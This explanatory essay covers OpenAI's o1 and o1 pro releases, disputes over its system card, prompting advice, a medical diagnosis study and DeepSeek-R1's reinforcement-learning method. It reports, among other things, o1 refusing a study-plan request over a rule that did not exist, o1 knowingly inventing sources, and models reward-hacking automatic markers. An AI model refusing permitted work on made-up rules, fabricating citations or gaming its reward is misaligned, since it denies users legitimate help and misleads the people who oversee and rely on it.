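On 5 December 2024 OpenAI released the full o1 to everyone with a paid ChatGPT plan, and on 17 December it opened a newer version to outside developers. OpenAI had blamed o1-preview's weakness on the model being unfinished, so the two releases showed how much adding the missing features would help. Some of the autumn's complaints disappeared within weeks, but several of those that remained had little to do with features.

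### What OpenAI added

The full o1 accepted pictures as well as text, and it answered simple questions quickly while thinking longer about hard ones. GoTranscript's *OpenAI Launches O1 Model and ChatGPT Pro Tier (Full Transcript)* records a presenter at the launch admitting that o1-preview "would think for 10 seconds if you said hi to it". In OpenAI's tests with human judges, the full o1 made major mistakes about 34% less often than o1-preview, and its thinking was about 50% faster.

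The 34% is hard to interpret without knowing how often o1-preview made major mistakes. The drop could be from 30 questions in 100 to about 20, or from 3 to about 2. The Algorithmic Bridge, a newsletter on AI, also found the claim vague, because OpenAI had described the questions only as difficult and "real-world".

In *OpenAI o1 and new tools for developers*, OpenAI (2024) called the model "production-ready". Besides function calling, the release included structured outputs, which make the model reply in a format the developer has defined so that other software can read it. A setting called `reasoning_effort` let developers choose how long the model should think. As with o1-preview, only developers in the highest usage tier could use the model at first.

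| Complaint about o1-preview | Position at the end of December 2024 |
|---|---|
| No image input | Fixed |
| No function calling | Fixed |
| No standing instructions from the developer | Fixed, through "developer messages" |
| Too much thinking | 60% fewer reasoning tokens on average, and a setting to control it |
| No streaming for developers | Still missing from o1 |
| No web browsing | Still missing |
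| No running of code while thinking | Still missing |
| High price per token | Unchanged |

The price appears to have stayed at $15 per million input tokens and $60 per million output tokens, since SiliconANGLE (2024) gave the same amounts per 750,000 words. But o1 used fewer tokens than o1-preview. The sample question that cost 32.6 cents on o1-preview, with 5,000 reasoning tokens, would cost 14.6 cents on o1 if it used only 2,000. That is still about 21 times what the question cost on GPT-4o in September.

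### o1 pro and the $200 plan

On the day it released the full o1, OpenAI also introduced a subscription at $200 a month, ten times the price of the ordinary paid plan. OpenAI's *Introducing ChatGPT Pro* describes a plan with unlimited use of o1 and access to o1 pro mode, which uses more computation on each question. Answers in pro mode took so long that ChatGPT showed a progress bar and sent a notification when one was ready.

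OpenAI presented reliability as the main strength of o1 pro, and measured it by counting a question as solved only if the model got it right in all four attempts. DeepLearning.AI's *Higher Reasoning* reports that on the AIME, a school mathematics contest, o1 scored 78% and o1 pro 86% with one attempt. Under the stricter rule, o1 scored 67% and o1 pro 80%.

A model with a 78% chance on every question would get all four attempts right only 37% of the time ($0.78^4\approx0.37$). o1's 67% was much higher, so it must have solved most questions every time and had trouble with the same few. That consistency is useful in daily work, since a person who has learned which tasks a model can do needs to check it less. It also limits what a more expensive mode can add. On a 15-question exam, o1 solved about 10 dependably and o1 pro about 12.

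OpenAI later sold o1 pro to developers too, at ten times the price of o1. Willison worked out that o1 pro cost a thousand times as much per token as GPT-4o mini, OpenAI's cheapest model.

### What did not improve

The missing tools mattered most for work that depends on current information or exact calculation. In its system card for the full o1, OpenAI wrote that the model "does not support code execution or file editing tools". This seems to conflict with the company's later paper on programming contests, which describes o1 as trained to run code, but even if o1 had learned to do this, customers could not use the ability.

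Without web search, o1 still made up sources. Asked to cite papers about X-ray detectors, it listed several, and OpenAI's staff could not find the first of them. Such cases had apparently become rarer. In 0.04% of answers, OpenAI's monitor found evidence that the model knew it was inventing something, down from 0.38% in September. More often, in 0.09% of answers, o1 held back information because of a rule that didn't exist. When one user wanted help with a study plan, apparently for an application to a Chinese university, o1 refused because it reasoned that this would be cheating, which it compared to doping.

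The scores OpenAI published on 17 December show that further training had helped most with math and coding problems. o1 scored 79.2% on the AIME, up from 42.0% for o1-preview, and 76.6% on a set of coding problems called LiveBench, up from 52.3%. It improved less at repairing real software, fixing 48.9% of the faults in SWE-bench Verified, against 41.3% for o1-preview. On SimpleQA, the test of short factual questions, o1 scored 42.6%, almost the same as o1-preview's 42.4%.

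Writing had not improved either, as far as OpenAI's tests show. When people compared short political messages written by the latest GPT-4o and by a version of o1 without its final safety training, they preferred o1's only 47.1% of the time. In September, o1-preview had been slightly ahead of the GPT-4o of that time, but OpenAI had since updated GPT-4o using more data on what users prefer.

The full o1 was also better at recognizing questions that did not contain enough information to answer. It correctly chose "unknown" 96% of the time, about as often as GPT-4o, up from 63% for o1-preview. OpenAI must have made this improvement through training, not packaging. That o1-preview was unfinished therefore explains more than its missing features, but it does not explain its weaknesses in factual recall and prose, which stayed about the same in o1.

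### Which o1 did OpenAI test?

The full o1 scored lower than o1-preview on some tests in the system card. It scored 40.9% on software repairs, against 41.3% for o1-preview, and 13% on college-level hacking exercises, against 25%. In contests that involve building machine learning models, with ten attempts at each, o1 won at least a bronze medal in 24% of cases and o1-preview in 37%. Dylan Patel, an industry analyst, concluded on X that the new model was worse than the preview in many ways.

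An OpenAI employee who posts as Roon replied that the company had run some of these tests on an earlier version, which followed instructions less well. He wrote that the released o1 was better than the preview "in every meaningful way", and that he wasn't sure why OpenAI had not communicated this better. Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a widely read AI newsletter, criticized the use of an earlier version at length in *The o1 System Card Is Not About o1*. He pointed out that a system card is meant to show whether a model is safe to release, and that testing a weaker version can miss a danger in the stronger one. He also could not tell whether anybody had tested o1 pro.

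OpenAI had partly disclosed the difference. It wrote in the card that the model in its tests of catastrophic risk was "near-final", and that METR, the outside evaluator, had received an "earlier checkpoint". Mowshowitz overlooked this when he assumed that METR had tested the finished o1. He also applied Roon's remark to nearly the whole card, although Roon had spoken only of the risk tests. But OpenAI's disclosures were hard to find, and the card is confusing elsewhere too. OpenAI reports how often its monitor flagged o1's answers, then describes the answers as o1-preview's, which makes the apparent fall in invented sources less certain.

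Mowshowitz sent OpenAI a draft and asked for clarification on 11 December, but had received no substantive reply when he published two days later. OpenAI came closest to an official answer on 17 December, when it released new scores with the developer version. But it described that version as newly trained from the one released in ChatGPT two weeks earlier, so the new scores were not for the model subscribers had been using either.

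Because of the dispute, the card's low scores on software and hacking are weak evidence that the finished o1 was no better than the preview. METR's result also needs care because it depended on the scaffold. With a simple scaffold, the earlier version of o1 did worse than the best public model, but with a better one it did about as well as people who had two hours for each task. METR judged that around 70% of the remaining failures were probably spurious, often because the model used its tools incorrectly. That suggests an able model with a fixable problem, though the problem was a lack of practice with tools rather than a missing product feature.

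### Were people asking it the wrong way?

Some users blamed o1's poor answers on how people prompted it. *o1 isn't a chat model (and that's the point)* (Hylak, 2025) is the best-known version of this argument. Ben Hylak, a software founder who had worked on Apple's visionOS, subscribed to the $200 plan as soon as OpenAI announced it. After a day, he decided o1 pro was garbage. Each question took five minutes and produced a long, self-contradictory answer with diagrams he hadn't asked for. Then he noticed that people whose judgement he respected were amazed by the same model, and concluded that he had been using it like a chat model.

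A person usually starts a chat with a short question and supplies the details as the model asks for them or gets things wrong. Hylak found that o1 took a short question at face value and did not try to find out more. He recommended giving it a brief instead:

1. Include about ten times as much background as seems necessary, such as what the company does, how its databases are organised, and what has already failed.
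2. Describe exactly what the result should be, and leave the method to the model.
3. Ask for one specific thing at a time, because the model does its reasoning before it starts to answer.

Used this way, o1 wrote whole files of code on the first try, usually without errors. Hylak came to think of it as a "report generator" that felt more like email than conversation.

His change of mind is evidence because the model was the same before and after, but he is only one programmer and he ran no comparison. A full brief would have helped GPT-4o or Claude as well, so his success does not show how much of the gain was specific to o1. His advice to include as much background as possible also conflicts with OpenAI's advice to developers using o1-preview, which was to supply only the most relevant documents. Both can be right if the brief contains facts the model needs and the documents are mostly irrelevant,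 but then the user has to know in advance which material is relevant.

Hylak himself described faults that no brief could fix. o1 often reasoned at unnecessary length on very simple tasks. The ChatGPT app frequently failed to produce an answer, and o1 mostly did not work on phones. For developers, o1 lacked streaming, which o1-preview had gained by then. OpenAI later added streaming to o1, and its documentation now marks both models as deprecated. Hylak also thought o1 was bad at writing. When he tried to get it to write his essay, it produced a "bland school report", however often he corrected it.

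The argument works best for large, hard tasks. Spending ten minutes on a brief is worthwhile if it saves an engineer a day, but nobody will do that to get a two-line email. Nest (2025), in *It Takes Two to Tango*, suggested having GPT-4o write the briefs for o1, which saves effort but requires two products for one task. OpenAI had also put o1 in the same menu as GPT-4o, behind the same text box, so it was reasonable to treat it as a chat model, and the product's design was partly at fault when people prompted it badly.

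The tendency to take questions at face value may come from training on contest problems, which rarely require a model to infer what the questioner meant. OpenAI has not confirmed this, but it would explain why o1 did well with a complete brief and badly with a casual question.

### A test on doctors' work

The strongest evidence that o1 was useful beyond puzzles comes from medicine. *Performance of a large language model on the reasoning tasks of a physician* (Brodeur, Buckley and colleagues, *Science*, 30 April 2026) compared OpenAI's models with hundreds of doctors. Five experiments used o1-preview on written cases, and a sixth used the full o1 on real emergency patients.

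The largest set of written cases was 143 difficult diagnoses from the *New England Journal of Medicine*. o1-preview listed the right diagnosis among its possibilities in 78.3% of them and put it first in 52%. On the 70 cases that an earlier study had given to GPT-4, o1-preview named the exact diagnosis or a very close one in 88.6%, against 72.9% for GPT-4. Memory of published cases does not seem to explain the result. o1-preview found the right diagnosis in 73.5% of cases from after its training data ended and 79.8% of older ones, a difference that was not statistically significant.

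o1-preview had its biggest lead in five cases about what to do next for a patient. Doctors graded the answers against a list of points agreed by experts, and the median score was 89% for o1-preview, 42% for GPT-4 and 34% for physicians with ordinary reference sources. Deciding what to do next is more open-ended than naming a disease, so the result counts against the idea that o1 was good only where a program could mark the answer, although five cases is a very small sample.

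The emergency experiment used the records of 76 patients at a Boston hospital, as doctors and nurses had written them. o1, GPT-4o and two experienced physicians each listed up to five possible diagnoses at three points in each patient's stay. Two other physicians graded the lists. They were not told who had written them and could rarely tell. The table gives the share of cases in which a list contained the exact diagnosis or a very close one.

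| Stage | o1 | Physician 1 | Physician 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arrival and triage | 67.1% | 55.3% | 50.0% |
| First examination by a doctor | 72.4% | 61.8% | 52.6% |
| Admission to a ward or intensive care | 81.6% | 78.9% | 69.7% |

At triage, o1 was right for 51 patients and the better of the two physicians for 42. o1's lead was widest at this stage, when the least information was available, and had nearly disappeared by admission.

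These were unedited hospital records, so o1 could evidently cope with some of the disorder of real work. But two physicians are a small sample, and both specialized in internal medicine, not emergency medicine. The graders gave the same score only 54% of the time. The experiment used only written information, whereas a doctor can also see and hear the patient. Gustavo Carneiro, a professor of AI quoted in the Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to study evaluating performance of a large language model*, objected to a press release's mention of emergency room decisions, because the doctors and models had given second opinions on paper and had not treated anyone. Brodeur and colleagues call the experiment a proof of concept for the same reason, and note that deciding where a patient should go is often more urgent for emergency staff than identifying the disease.

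They also report tests in which o1-preview was no clear improvement. It was not significantly better than GPT-4 or the doctors at listing the diagnoses that a doctor must not miss. On six older, unpublished cases, it scored 97% and GPT-4 scored 92%, a difference that could easily be chance. The preprint by Brodeur, Buckley and colleagues (2024) had a bolder title, *Superhuman performance of a large language model on the reasoning tasks*, but the team dropped the word "superhuman" for the *Science* version.

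Those six cases also show that a capable model can be of little help to its users. GPT-4 alone scored 92%, but physicians who could consult it scored 76%, barely more than the 74% of physicians who could not. Brodeur and colleagues tested o1-preview only by itself, so their study doesn't show whether doctors would have done better with o1.

Diagnosis also suits the way of working that Hylak described. Someone else has collected and written down the facts, the model receives them all at once, and the user wants a considered report rather than a conversation. The study is good evidence that o1's reasoning carried over to a serious profession, but weaker evidence that it helped with work that consists mostly of collecting facts.

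### What other users found

Reactions to the full o1 were much warmer than those to the preview. Mowshowitz, who had thought o1-preview not worth using in most cases, described early opinions of the full o1 as "almost universally positive" in his collection of them, *o1 turns pro*. The economist Tyler Cowen found o1 hard to stump, and another user praised o1 pro's legal research. Derya Unutmaz, an immunologist, said it had given him great new ideas for a cancer therapy, though OpenAI had given him one of ten free subscriptions. By January, according to an editor's note to Hylak's essay, o1 led every ranking on LMArena, a website where people vote between anonymous answers.

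Most respondents to Mowshowitz's poll thought the $200 plan was mostly not worth the price, and very few thought ordinary users would get enough from it. Several programmers still preferred Claude 3.5 Sonnet for most requests because its code was cleaner and easier to maintain, and used o1 pro for bugs that nothing else had fixed. Mowshowitz, who spends his days reading and writing, noted that he had asked the models almost nothing on the day he wrote his review. He thought o1's reasoning carried over to other fields to some extent, but that such models mostly didn't show their special strength in fields without definite answers to train on.

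This is weak evidence, because his readers follow AI closely and a poll about a price does not measure whether o1 did a task better than GPT-4o. Few of these readers said that o1 was bad. More often, they complained that hard problems came up too rarely, or that using o1 meant leaving the program they were working in. Mowshowitz thought that o1 would be ten times better for coding if it were built into the code editor.

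## What open copies of the method revealed in 2025

OpenAI never published how it trained o1, so outsiders could not tell which of the model's weaknesses came from the training and which from the product around it. In January 2025 two Chinese companies, DeepSeek and Moonshot AI, described how they had trained their own reasoning models. DeepSeek also let anyone download its model, DeepSeek-R1, and published results for an early version that had learned only from checkable answers. Those results are the closest thing to a public test of that part of the method alone.

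### What outsiders had guessed

Guesses in late 2024 about how o1 worked centred on two ideas. One was tree search, the technique behind AlphaGo. A program breaks an answer into steps, tries several continuations of each, and uses a second model, called the value model, to estimate which branches are worth following. The leaked name Q*, which resembles the name of the A* search algorithm, had encouraged this guess. The other was that a reward model scored every step of o1's reasoning, as in the experiments that Lightman and colleagues published in 2023.

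*DeepSeek-R1* (Guo, Yang and colleagues, 2025) cites earlier work on process reward models and Monte Carlo tree search, and notes that none of it had matched o1's general reasoning. The DeepSeek team had tried both methods and given up on them.

DeepSeek had trouble applying tree search to language models. A chess position offers a few dozen legal moves, but a language model picks each token from a vocabulary of many thousands, so the branches multiply far faster. When DeepSeek limited the number of branches, the search could get stuck on mediocre solutions. The value model meant to guide the search was also hard to train.

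Step marking was difficult because it is hard to define a step in general reasoning and to judge whether an intermediate step is right. People label steps too slowly for training on this scale. An automatic marker makes mistakes, and the model in training learns to exploit them, which researchers call reward hacking. DeepSeek found that a step-marking model was still good at ranking finished answers, which is how Lightman and colleagues had used theirs. DeepSeek also said that its failures did not show that either approach was hopeless.

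Rewarding correct final answers was enough to train a reasoning model. In *Kimi k1.5*, Du, Gao and colleagues (2025) at Moonshot AI also scored answers as right or wrong, and used no tree search, value model or marking of individual steps. They dropped questions that were hard to mark or easy to guess, and began training with easier problems. Two companies published the same simple method in the same month, so its success probably didn't depend on anything peculiar to DeepSeek's set-up.

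### How the training works

DeepSeek made R1-Zero by applying reinforcement learning directly to DeepSeek-V3-Base, a pretrained model with 671 billion parameters. In a short template, DeepSeek instructed the model to write its reasoning between one pair of markers and its answer between another, but gave no advice on how to reason. A program then rewarded the model for using this format and for answering correctly. The program checked mathematics by comparing the model's final answer, which the model put in a box, with the known one, and it checked code by running tests.

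Even contest problems need preparation before a program can mark solutions to them. For R1, DeepSeek collected 5,151 problems from Codeforces and 2,504 from AtCoder, a similar Japanese site, but neither site publishes its tests. The researchers had an older model write programs that generate tests. They threw out tests that known correct solutions failed, and kept a selection that caught known wrong solutions.

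The training algorithm is group relative policy optimization (GRPO). For each question, the model writes a group of $G$ answers, which earn rewards $r_1,\dots,r_G$. Each answer then gets an advantage, a number that measures how much better or worse it did than the rest of its group:

$$A_i=\frac{r_i-\operatorname{mean}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}{\operatorname{std}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}$$

Suppose the model answers a question eight times and is right twice. Right answers get a reward of 1 and wrong ones get 0, so the mean reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is about 0.433. Each right answer gets an advantage of $0.75/0.433\approx+1.73$, and each wrong one gets $-0.25/0.433\approx-0.58$. Training makes the tokens of the two right answers more likely and those of the six wrong ones less likely. If only one answer in eight is right, its advantage is +2.65.

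If all eight are wrong, every reward equals the mean, every advantage is zero, and the model learns nothing from the question. The same happens when all eight are right. (The standard deviation is also zero in these cases, so programs have to avoid dividing by it.)

The full rule limits how far the model can move at once. Training adjusts the model to maximise

$$J=\mathbb{E}\left[\frac{1}{G}\sum_{i=1}^{G}\min\big(\rho_iA_i,\ \operatorname{clip}(\rho_i,1-\varepsilon,1+\varepsilon)\,A_i\big)-\beta D_{\mathrm{KL}}\right]$$

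where $\rho_i$ is the probability of answer $i$ under the updated model divided by its probability under the model that wrote it. With $\varepsilon=0.2$, for example, a right answer stops earning credit once its probability has risen by 20% in one round. The last term is a penalty for drifting away from a reference copy of the model, and $\beta$ sets its size.

The STaR loop of 2022 learned only from successful attempts, whereas GRPO also learns from failed ones. GRPO needs less compute than earlier methods of its kind, which use a second model, typically as large as the first, to estimate how good an average attempt would be. GRPO instead uses the average score of a group of attempts. It has since become the de facto standard for such training, according to *Context Bootstrapped Reinforcement Learning* (2026).

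The algorithm therefore needs tasks that a program can check and that the model sometimes solves. In one experiment, Guo and colleagues sampled 16 answers to each question. If a model solves a problem one time in ten, about 81% of such groups contain at least one right answer. The share falls to 15% if it succeeds one time in a hundred, and to 1.6% at one in a thousand, so almost all the computation is wasted. This is a good reason to start with easier problems, as Du and colleagues did. *Context Bootstrapped Reinforcement Learning* adds that rewards become especially scarce when a model has had no exposure to a subject or a style of reasoning.

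School mathematics suits these conditions unusually well because its problems are finely graded by difficulty. On the MATH problems, R1-Zero quickly reached 90% to 95% on the three easiest levels, then improved from about 55% to 90% on the hardest. Much office work isn't graded this way, and a model that has never completed a month-long project has no successful attempt to learn from.

### From R1-Zero to R1

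During training, R1-Zero's single-attempt score on the AIME rose from 15.6% to 71.0%. With a majority vote over 64 answers, it reached 86.7%, above the 83.3% that OpenAI had reported for o1 in September 2024. The model's reasoning also grew from hundreds of tokens to thousands, although nobody had asked it to reason at greater length, and it began to go back over its own steps. The word "wait" hardly appeared early in training, turned up occasionally between steps 4,000 and 7,000, and became much more frequent after step 8,000. Brown and Lightman recalled that o1's backtracking had also appeared without anyone building it in.

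R1-Zero was no product, though. Its reasoning was hard to read and switched between languages. DeepSeek built R1 from the same base model in four stages:

1. The researchers trained the base model on a few thousand long, readable examples of reasoning. To make them, people rewrote some of R1-Zero's correct workings in a conversational style, a language model rewrote others to match, and people checked the results.
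2. They ran the reinforcement learning again on mathematics, code, science and logic, with an extra reward for staying in one language. That reward made the reasoning more readable and the model very slightly worse at the tests.
3. They had this model answer a large set of questions and kept about 600,000 correct, readable answers. They added about 200,000 examples of writing, factual questions, translation and other general work, and trained the original base model afresh on all 800,000.
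4. They ran a final round of reinforcement learning on requests of every kind. Programs marked the mathematics, code and logic, while reward models scored the rest.

An expanded version of the paper allows a comparison between R1-Zero, R1 and DeepSeek-V3, the company's ordinary chat model, which shares their base. (It gives R1-Zero a higher AIME score than the January version did.)

| Test | DeepSeek-V3 | R1-Zero | R1 |
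|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024, one answer | 39.2% | 77.9% | 79.8% |
| Codeforces rating | 1,134 | 1,444 | 2,029 |
| FRAMES, questions about long documents | 73.3% | 82.3% | 82.5% |
| SWE-bench Verified, repairs to real software | 42.0% | 43.2% | 49.2% |
| Aider, edits to code | 49.6% | 12.2% | 53.3% |
| IF-Eval, instructions about format | 86.1% | 46.6% | 83.3% |
| AlpacaEval, open-ended requests | 70.0% | 24.7% | 87.6% |

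R1-Zero scored twice as high as the chat model on contest mathematics but was far worse at following instructions. On format instructions, it scored below even its own base model, which reached 58.6% without further training. Rewarding right answers had improved the model's problem-solving but weakened other qualities that people want from an assistant.

The AlpacaEval figure overstates how poor R1-Zero's replies were. GPT-4 Turbo, the judge in that test, was given only the text after the reasoning, where R1-Zero often put nothing but the final answer. Aider also requires edits in a fixed format. Some of these failures were therefore in presentation, though a bare number is still a poor reply to a customer who asked for an explanation.

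The later training stages added only two points on the AIME but 63 on AlpacaEval. The gains went beyond presentation, since the Codeforces rating also rose sharply. However, R1 scored about nine points lower than R1-Zero on a Chinese mathematics contest and four points lower on the science questions of GPQA Diamond.

In the third stage, DeepSeek's training examples included simple greetings such as "hello", answered without any reasoning, whereas o1-preview would think for ten seconds if someone said hi. For other everyday requests, the researchers wanted the reasoning to start from the user's situation and needs, including unstated ones. They had a model write examples of this and people check them, and found that R1 interpreted requests more precisely as a result. Hylak had complained that o1 took short questions at face value. DeepSeek's experience suggests that developers can train a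 reasoning model not to do this, but that they need examples made for the purpose.

The fourth stage shows why developers could not simply use an automatic judge to score letters and memos. When DeepSeek used a reward model for helpfulness, the scores rose during training while performance on Codeforces fell. The model had learned to raise its score without getting better at the task, which is much harder to do when a sum is checked against a known answer.

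### R1's weak points beside o1's

Guo and colleagues end their paper by describing R1's weaknesses, many of which would have been familiar to o1's customers.

| Weak point | R1 | o1 |
|---|---|---|
| Requests to other software | Worse than V3 at function calling and at JSON, a standard data format | No function calling in the preview; OpenAI added it and structured outputs in December 2024 |
| Long conversations | Worse than V3 | Hylak found it more like email than chat |
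| Sensitivity to prompts | Worked examples in the prompt lowered its scores | Extra documents could make it overcomplicate its answers |
| Real software | No huge improvement over V3 | Much smaller gains than in programming contests |
| Other languages | Sometimes reasoned and replied in English to questions in other languages | No matching complaint; o1-preview beat GPT-4o in all 14 languages OpenAI tested |

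R1 could attempt function calling but did it worse than a chat model built on the same base model. This counts against the idea that o1 lacked only the product features around the model, and it supports METR's impression that o1-preview's trouble with tools lay partly in the model itself.

R1's failures with JSON and longer conversations depended partly on what its developers chose to include in training, so they don't fit the usual explanation that reasoning models were weak wherever a program couldn't mark the result. DeepSeek could have rewarded valid JSON, which a program can check instantly, but it had concentrated on other things. Almost all of the 800,000 training examples consisted of one request and one reply, and Guo and colleagues suspect that this limited R1 in longer exchanges.

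Software repair is a third case, in which a program can often mark the work using a project's own tests, but only slowly. In one of DeepSeek's experiments, each round of training produced 8,192 answers. Comparing that many boxed numbers with the correct ones takes moments. If testing each answer took a minute, one machine would need more than five days for a single round. Guo and colleagues say they had done little large-scale reinforcement learning on software engineering because evaluation took so long. R1 beat V3 by seven points on SWE-bench Verified and by 40 on the AIME. The researchers planned to run the marking alongside the training in future versions so that it wouldn't hold the training up.

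Guo and colleagues' advice to R1 users is also close to what Hylak had worked out for o1 by trial and error. They recommend describing the problem directly, specifying the format of the result and leaving out worked examples. Worked examples had made chain-of-thought prompting succeed in 2022, but a model that has learned its own way of reasoning apparently does better without them.

### How much R1 reveals about o1

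R1 and the December version of o1 had very similar scores. R1 solved 79.8% of the AIME problems and o1 solved 79.2%. Their Codeforces ratings were 2,029 and 2,061, and they scored 49.2% and 48.9% on SWE-bench Verified. On the 2025 AIME, a newer contest, o1 was slightly ahead, with 80% against 75%. These results make R1 evidence about o1, but they don't show how OpenAI built o1, because similar results can come from different methods and OpenAI had its own base model, data and later stages of training.

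The comparison would also mean less if DeepSeek had trained R1 on o1's output. OpenAI researchers suspected DeepSeek of using output from OpenAI's models, according to January 2025 press reports cited in Scientific American's *Secrets of DeepSeek AI Model Revealed in Landmark Paper*. DeepSeek told the referees of its later paper in *Nature* that R1 had not learned by copying reasoning examples from OpenAI's models. It has not published its training data, so outsiders cannot confirm this. Wholesale copying is unlikely because OpenAI hid o1's raw reasoning and the training data for DeepSeek's base model ended in July 2024, two months before o1-preview came out. R1-Zero also had no worked examples to learn from after pretraining.

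The *Nature* version, *DeepSeek-R1 incentivizes reasoning in LLMs through reinforcement learning*, appeared on 17 September 2025. One of its referees was Subbarao Kambhampati, whose team had tested o1-preview on block-stacking puzzles. He told Science News, in *A look under the hood of DeepSeek's AI models*, that by submitting the paper to peer review DeepSeek had "basically showed its hand", so that others could verify and improve its methods. He also thought it was too early to draw conclusions about what goes on inside the models.

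Better support for the link comes from Ashvin Nair, who worked on o1 and o3 at OpenAI before he moved to Cursor, a company that makes an AI code editor. In a December 2025 interview on the Latent Space podcast, *IMO/IOI Gold, OpenAI o3/GPT-5, and Cursor Composer*, the host asked him whether DeepSeek had been right about the method. Nair replied that many laboratories had converged on a fairly similar way of doing reinforcement learning. He also described the demonstration that had persuaded OpenAI to invest, in terms that could equally describe R1-Zero. Reinforcement learning on quite a small model had produced interesting reasoning and surprisingly good mathematics scores, which would otherwise have taken a lot more pretraining.

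Pachocki's remark that OpenAI has tried to score only outcomes is also consistent with how R1-Zero was trained, so it is reasonable to conclude that the core of o1's training was similar. R1 is a poorer guide to what OpenAI did afterwards to make the model readable, safe and pleasant to use, and that later work accounts for much of the difference between a puzzle-solver and a product.

### Does the skill carry over?

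Reasoning at length may help little with many everyday requests. *To CoT or not to CoT?*, a 2024 analysis, found that a chain of thought helps mainly on mathematics and on problems that involve manipulating symbols. OpenAI's science scores had shown a similar pattern, with a much bigger gain in physics than in biology. If writing out the steps does not help with a task, training a model to write better steps probably won't help much either.

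DeepSeek's results are more favorable to the method. R1 improved on V3 most in mathematics and the sciences, but it also improved in the social sciences and humanities, which surprised Guo and colleagues. They suggested that the long reasoning helped the model understand the questions. R1-Zero beat V3 by nine points at answering questions about long documents, although its training rewards came from problems whose answers a program could check. The later stages of R1's training, which included examples of general work, added almost nothing to that score, so the gain is fairly good evidence that training on checkable problems transfers to other tasks.

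All of these tests still have definite answers. The ability to work out an answer from material in the prompt or from memory carried over. R1-Zero's scores on IF-Eval and AlpacaEval show that the ability to follow format instructions or judge how much explanation a reader wants did not carry over.

### New ability or more reliable ability

Researchers have also argued over whether the training teaches a model anything new, even in mathematics. *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs Beyond the Base Model?* (Yue et al., 2025) raised the question by comparing a model before and after training, giving both versions many attempts at each problem and counting a problem as solved if any attempt succeeded.

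Before training, a model might solve one problem 2% of the time and another 1% of the time. After training, it might solve the first 60% of the time and never solve the second. Its average score on a single attempt would rise twentyfold, from 1.5% to 30%. But with 256 attempts at each problem, the base model would have a 99% chance of solving the first and a 92% chance of solving the second, while the trained model could solve only the first.

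Real models behaved somewhat like this. *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) summarizes the study as finding that standard training often improves the single-attempt score without enlarging the set of problems a model can solve in many attempts, and sometimes shrinks that set. An obvious reason is that a problem the model never solves produces no advantage in the algorithm, so training mostly makes the model more likely to choose solutions it could already find.

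Guo and colleagues at DeepSeek ran reinforcement learning on Qwen-32B, a smaller open model from the Chinese company Alibaba, for more than 10,000 steps, and it scored 47.0% on the AIME. A model of the same size trained to imitate R1's answers, without reinforcement learning, scored 72.6%. The small model could evidently learn the better way of reasoning but had not found it by trial and error. The researchers concluded that further progress might need stronger base models as well as more reinforcement learning.

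With enough attempts, a model can score well on Yue and colleagues' measure by luck. Someone who picked an AIME answer at random from the 1,000 possibilities would have about a 63% chance of being right at least once in 1,000 attempts. A language model guesses better than that, so a base model's high score over many attempts may include right answers reached by bad reasoning. Wen and colleagues (2026) argue for the other side in *Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards implicitly incentivizes correct reasoning in base LLMs*. *ProRL* also takes the more optimistic side, arguing that prolonged training does expand what a model can solve.

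*Curriculum Reinforcement Learning* accepts the limit that Yue and colleagues found but disputes that it is permanent. A model most needs to learn from problems just beyond its reach, but those problems give it no reward. Something outside the model has to make them solvable first, and the paper argues that an ordered course of problems can do this. Once the model learns to solve a problem it used to fail in any number of attempts, its limit has moved. If so, the limit Yue and colleagues found comes from the standard recipe and does not apply to every kind of reinforcement learning. Nobody outside OpenAI can run the test on o1, because it requires the base model.

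The dispute matters less than it may seem to o1's users, who usually want one answer and have no checker to pick the right one out of 256. Raising the chance of a correct answer from 2% to 60% makes a model far more useful to them, whether or not the base model already had the ability. But this kind of gain depends on the base model already succeeding sometimes. That would help explain why o1 improved so much at contest problems, which have many worked solutions on the web, and less at tasks whose steps people rarely write down.

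A right answer does not guarantee that the reasoning before it was good. *Outcome Rewards Do Not Guarantee Verifiable or Causally Important Reasoning* (2026) measures this in two ways. It cuts a model's reasoning short at various points and checks whether the answer changes. If the answer stays the same, the missing reasoning had little effect on it. It also tests whether another model can predict the answer from the reasoning. If it can't, the reasoning does not support the answer. The study finds that rewarding outcomes alone does not ensure that the reasoning affects the answer or supports it, and experiments with rewards that target these properties directly. Without them, it is harder to check a model's work by reading its reasoning.

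### Why a gold medal changed so little

The method is hard to extend to ordinary work because it relies on tasks with objective answers and automatic checkers, a limit that *SARL* (2026) describes as a "bottleneck of verifiability". Researchers are still working on ways around it. *G3PO* (November 2026) combines checkable rewards with preferences, as DeepSeek had done in the last stage of R1's training.

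Nair thinks the limits of the method explain why OpenAI's models could reach the gold-medal standard at the informatics olympiad without changing daily life much. When he joined OpenAI in September 2022, he would have taken such a result as a sign that AI was solved. Most programmers could not do olympiad problems at any decent level, he told Latent Space, yet their jobs were still proving hard to automate.

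His explanation is that reinforcement learning, as labs apply it to language models, "doesn't really generalize beyond the training distribution that much". With fairly little effort, it can make a model the best in the world at the tasks it trains on, but it does much less for other tasks. He also suspects that the whole field drifts towards whatever its tests reward. He had seen this as a doctoral student, when academic research on reinforcement learning seemed to be making great progress but, in hindsight, had mostly fitted its methods to the benchmarks. This can happen without anyone cheating, through thousands of small decisions about what to work on.

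Tworek has come to a related view. According to Stellar Moments, the summary of his January 2026 interview, he considers such models brilliant at what developers have trained them for and unable to get themselves unstuck elsewhere. Both men had left OpenAI by the time they said this, and Nair's new employer stands to gain if he is right, because it trains models for one kind of work, but both men helped build the systems they describe. Their view is hard to reconcile with McGrew's belief that mathematics makes a model better at law. The evidence from R1-Zero partly supports each view, because its training carried over to questions about documents but not to the habits of a good assistant.

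If training on some tasks does little to improve a model on others, Nair's remedy is to broaden the training until it includes work that people will pay for. He thinks the models lack information about the job rather than intelligence, and that programming is the easiest place to start because most of the relevant information is in the code and the terminal. Other jobs, such as his own at OpenAI, are harder. He spent about a year there running experiments on how to set up reinforcement learning at larger scales, and wrote little code. He learned from looking at hundreds of graphs and never wrote down most of what he learned. A model would have needed all of that knowledge to replace him, so he wants companies to design the product and the model together, with the product collecting the information the model needs.

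## How tool use turned reasoning models into products

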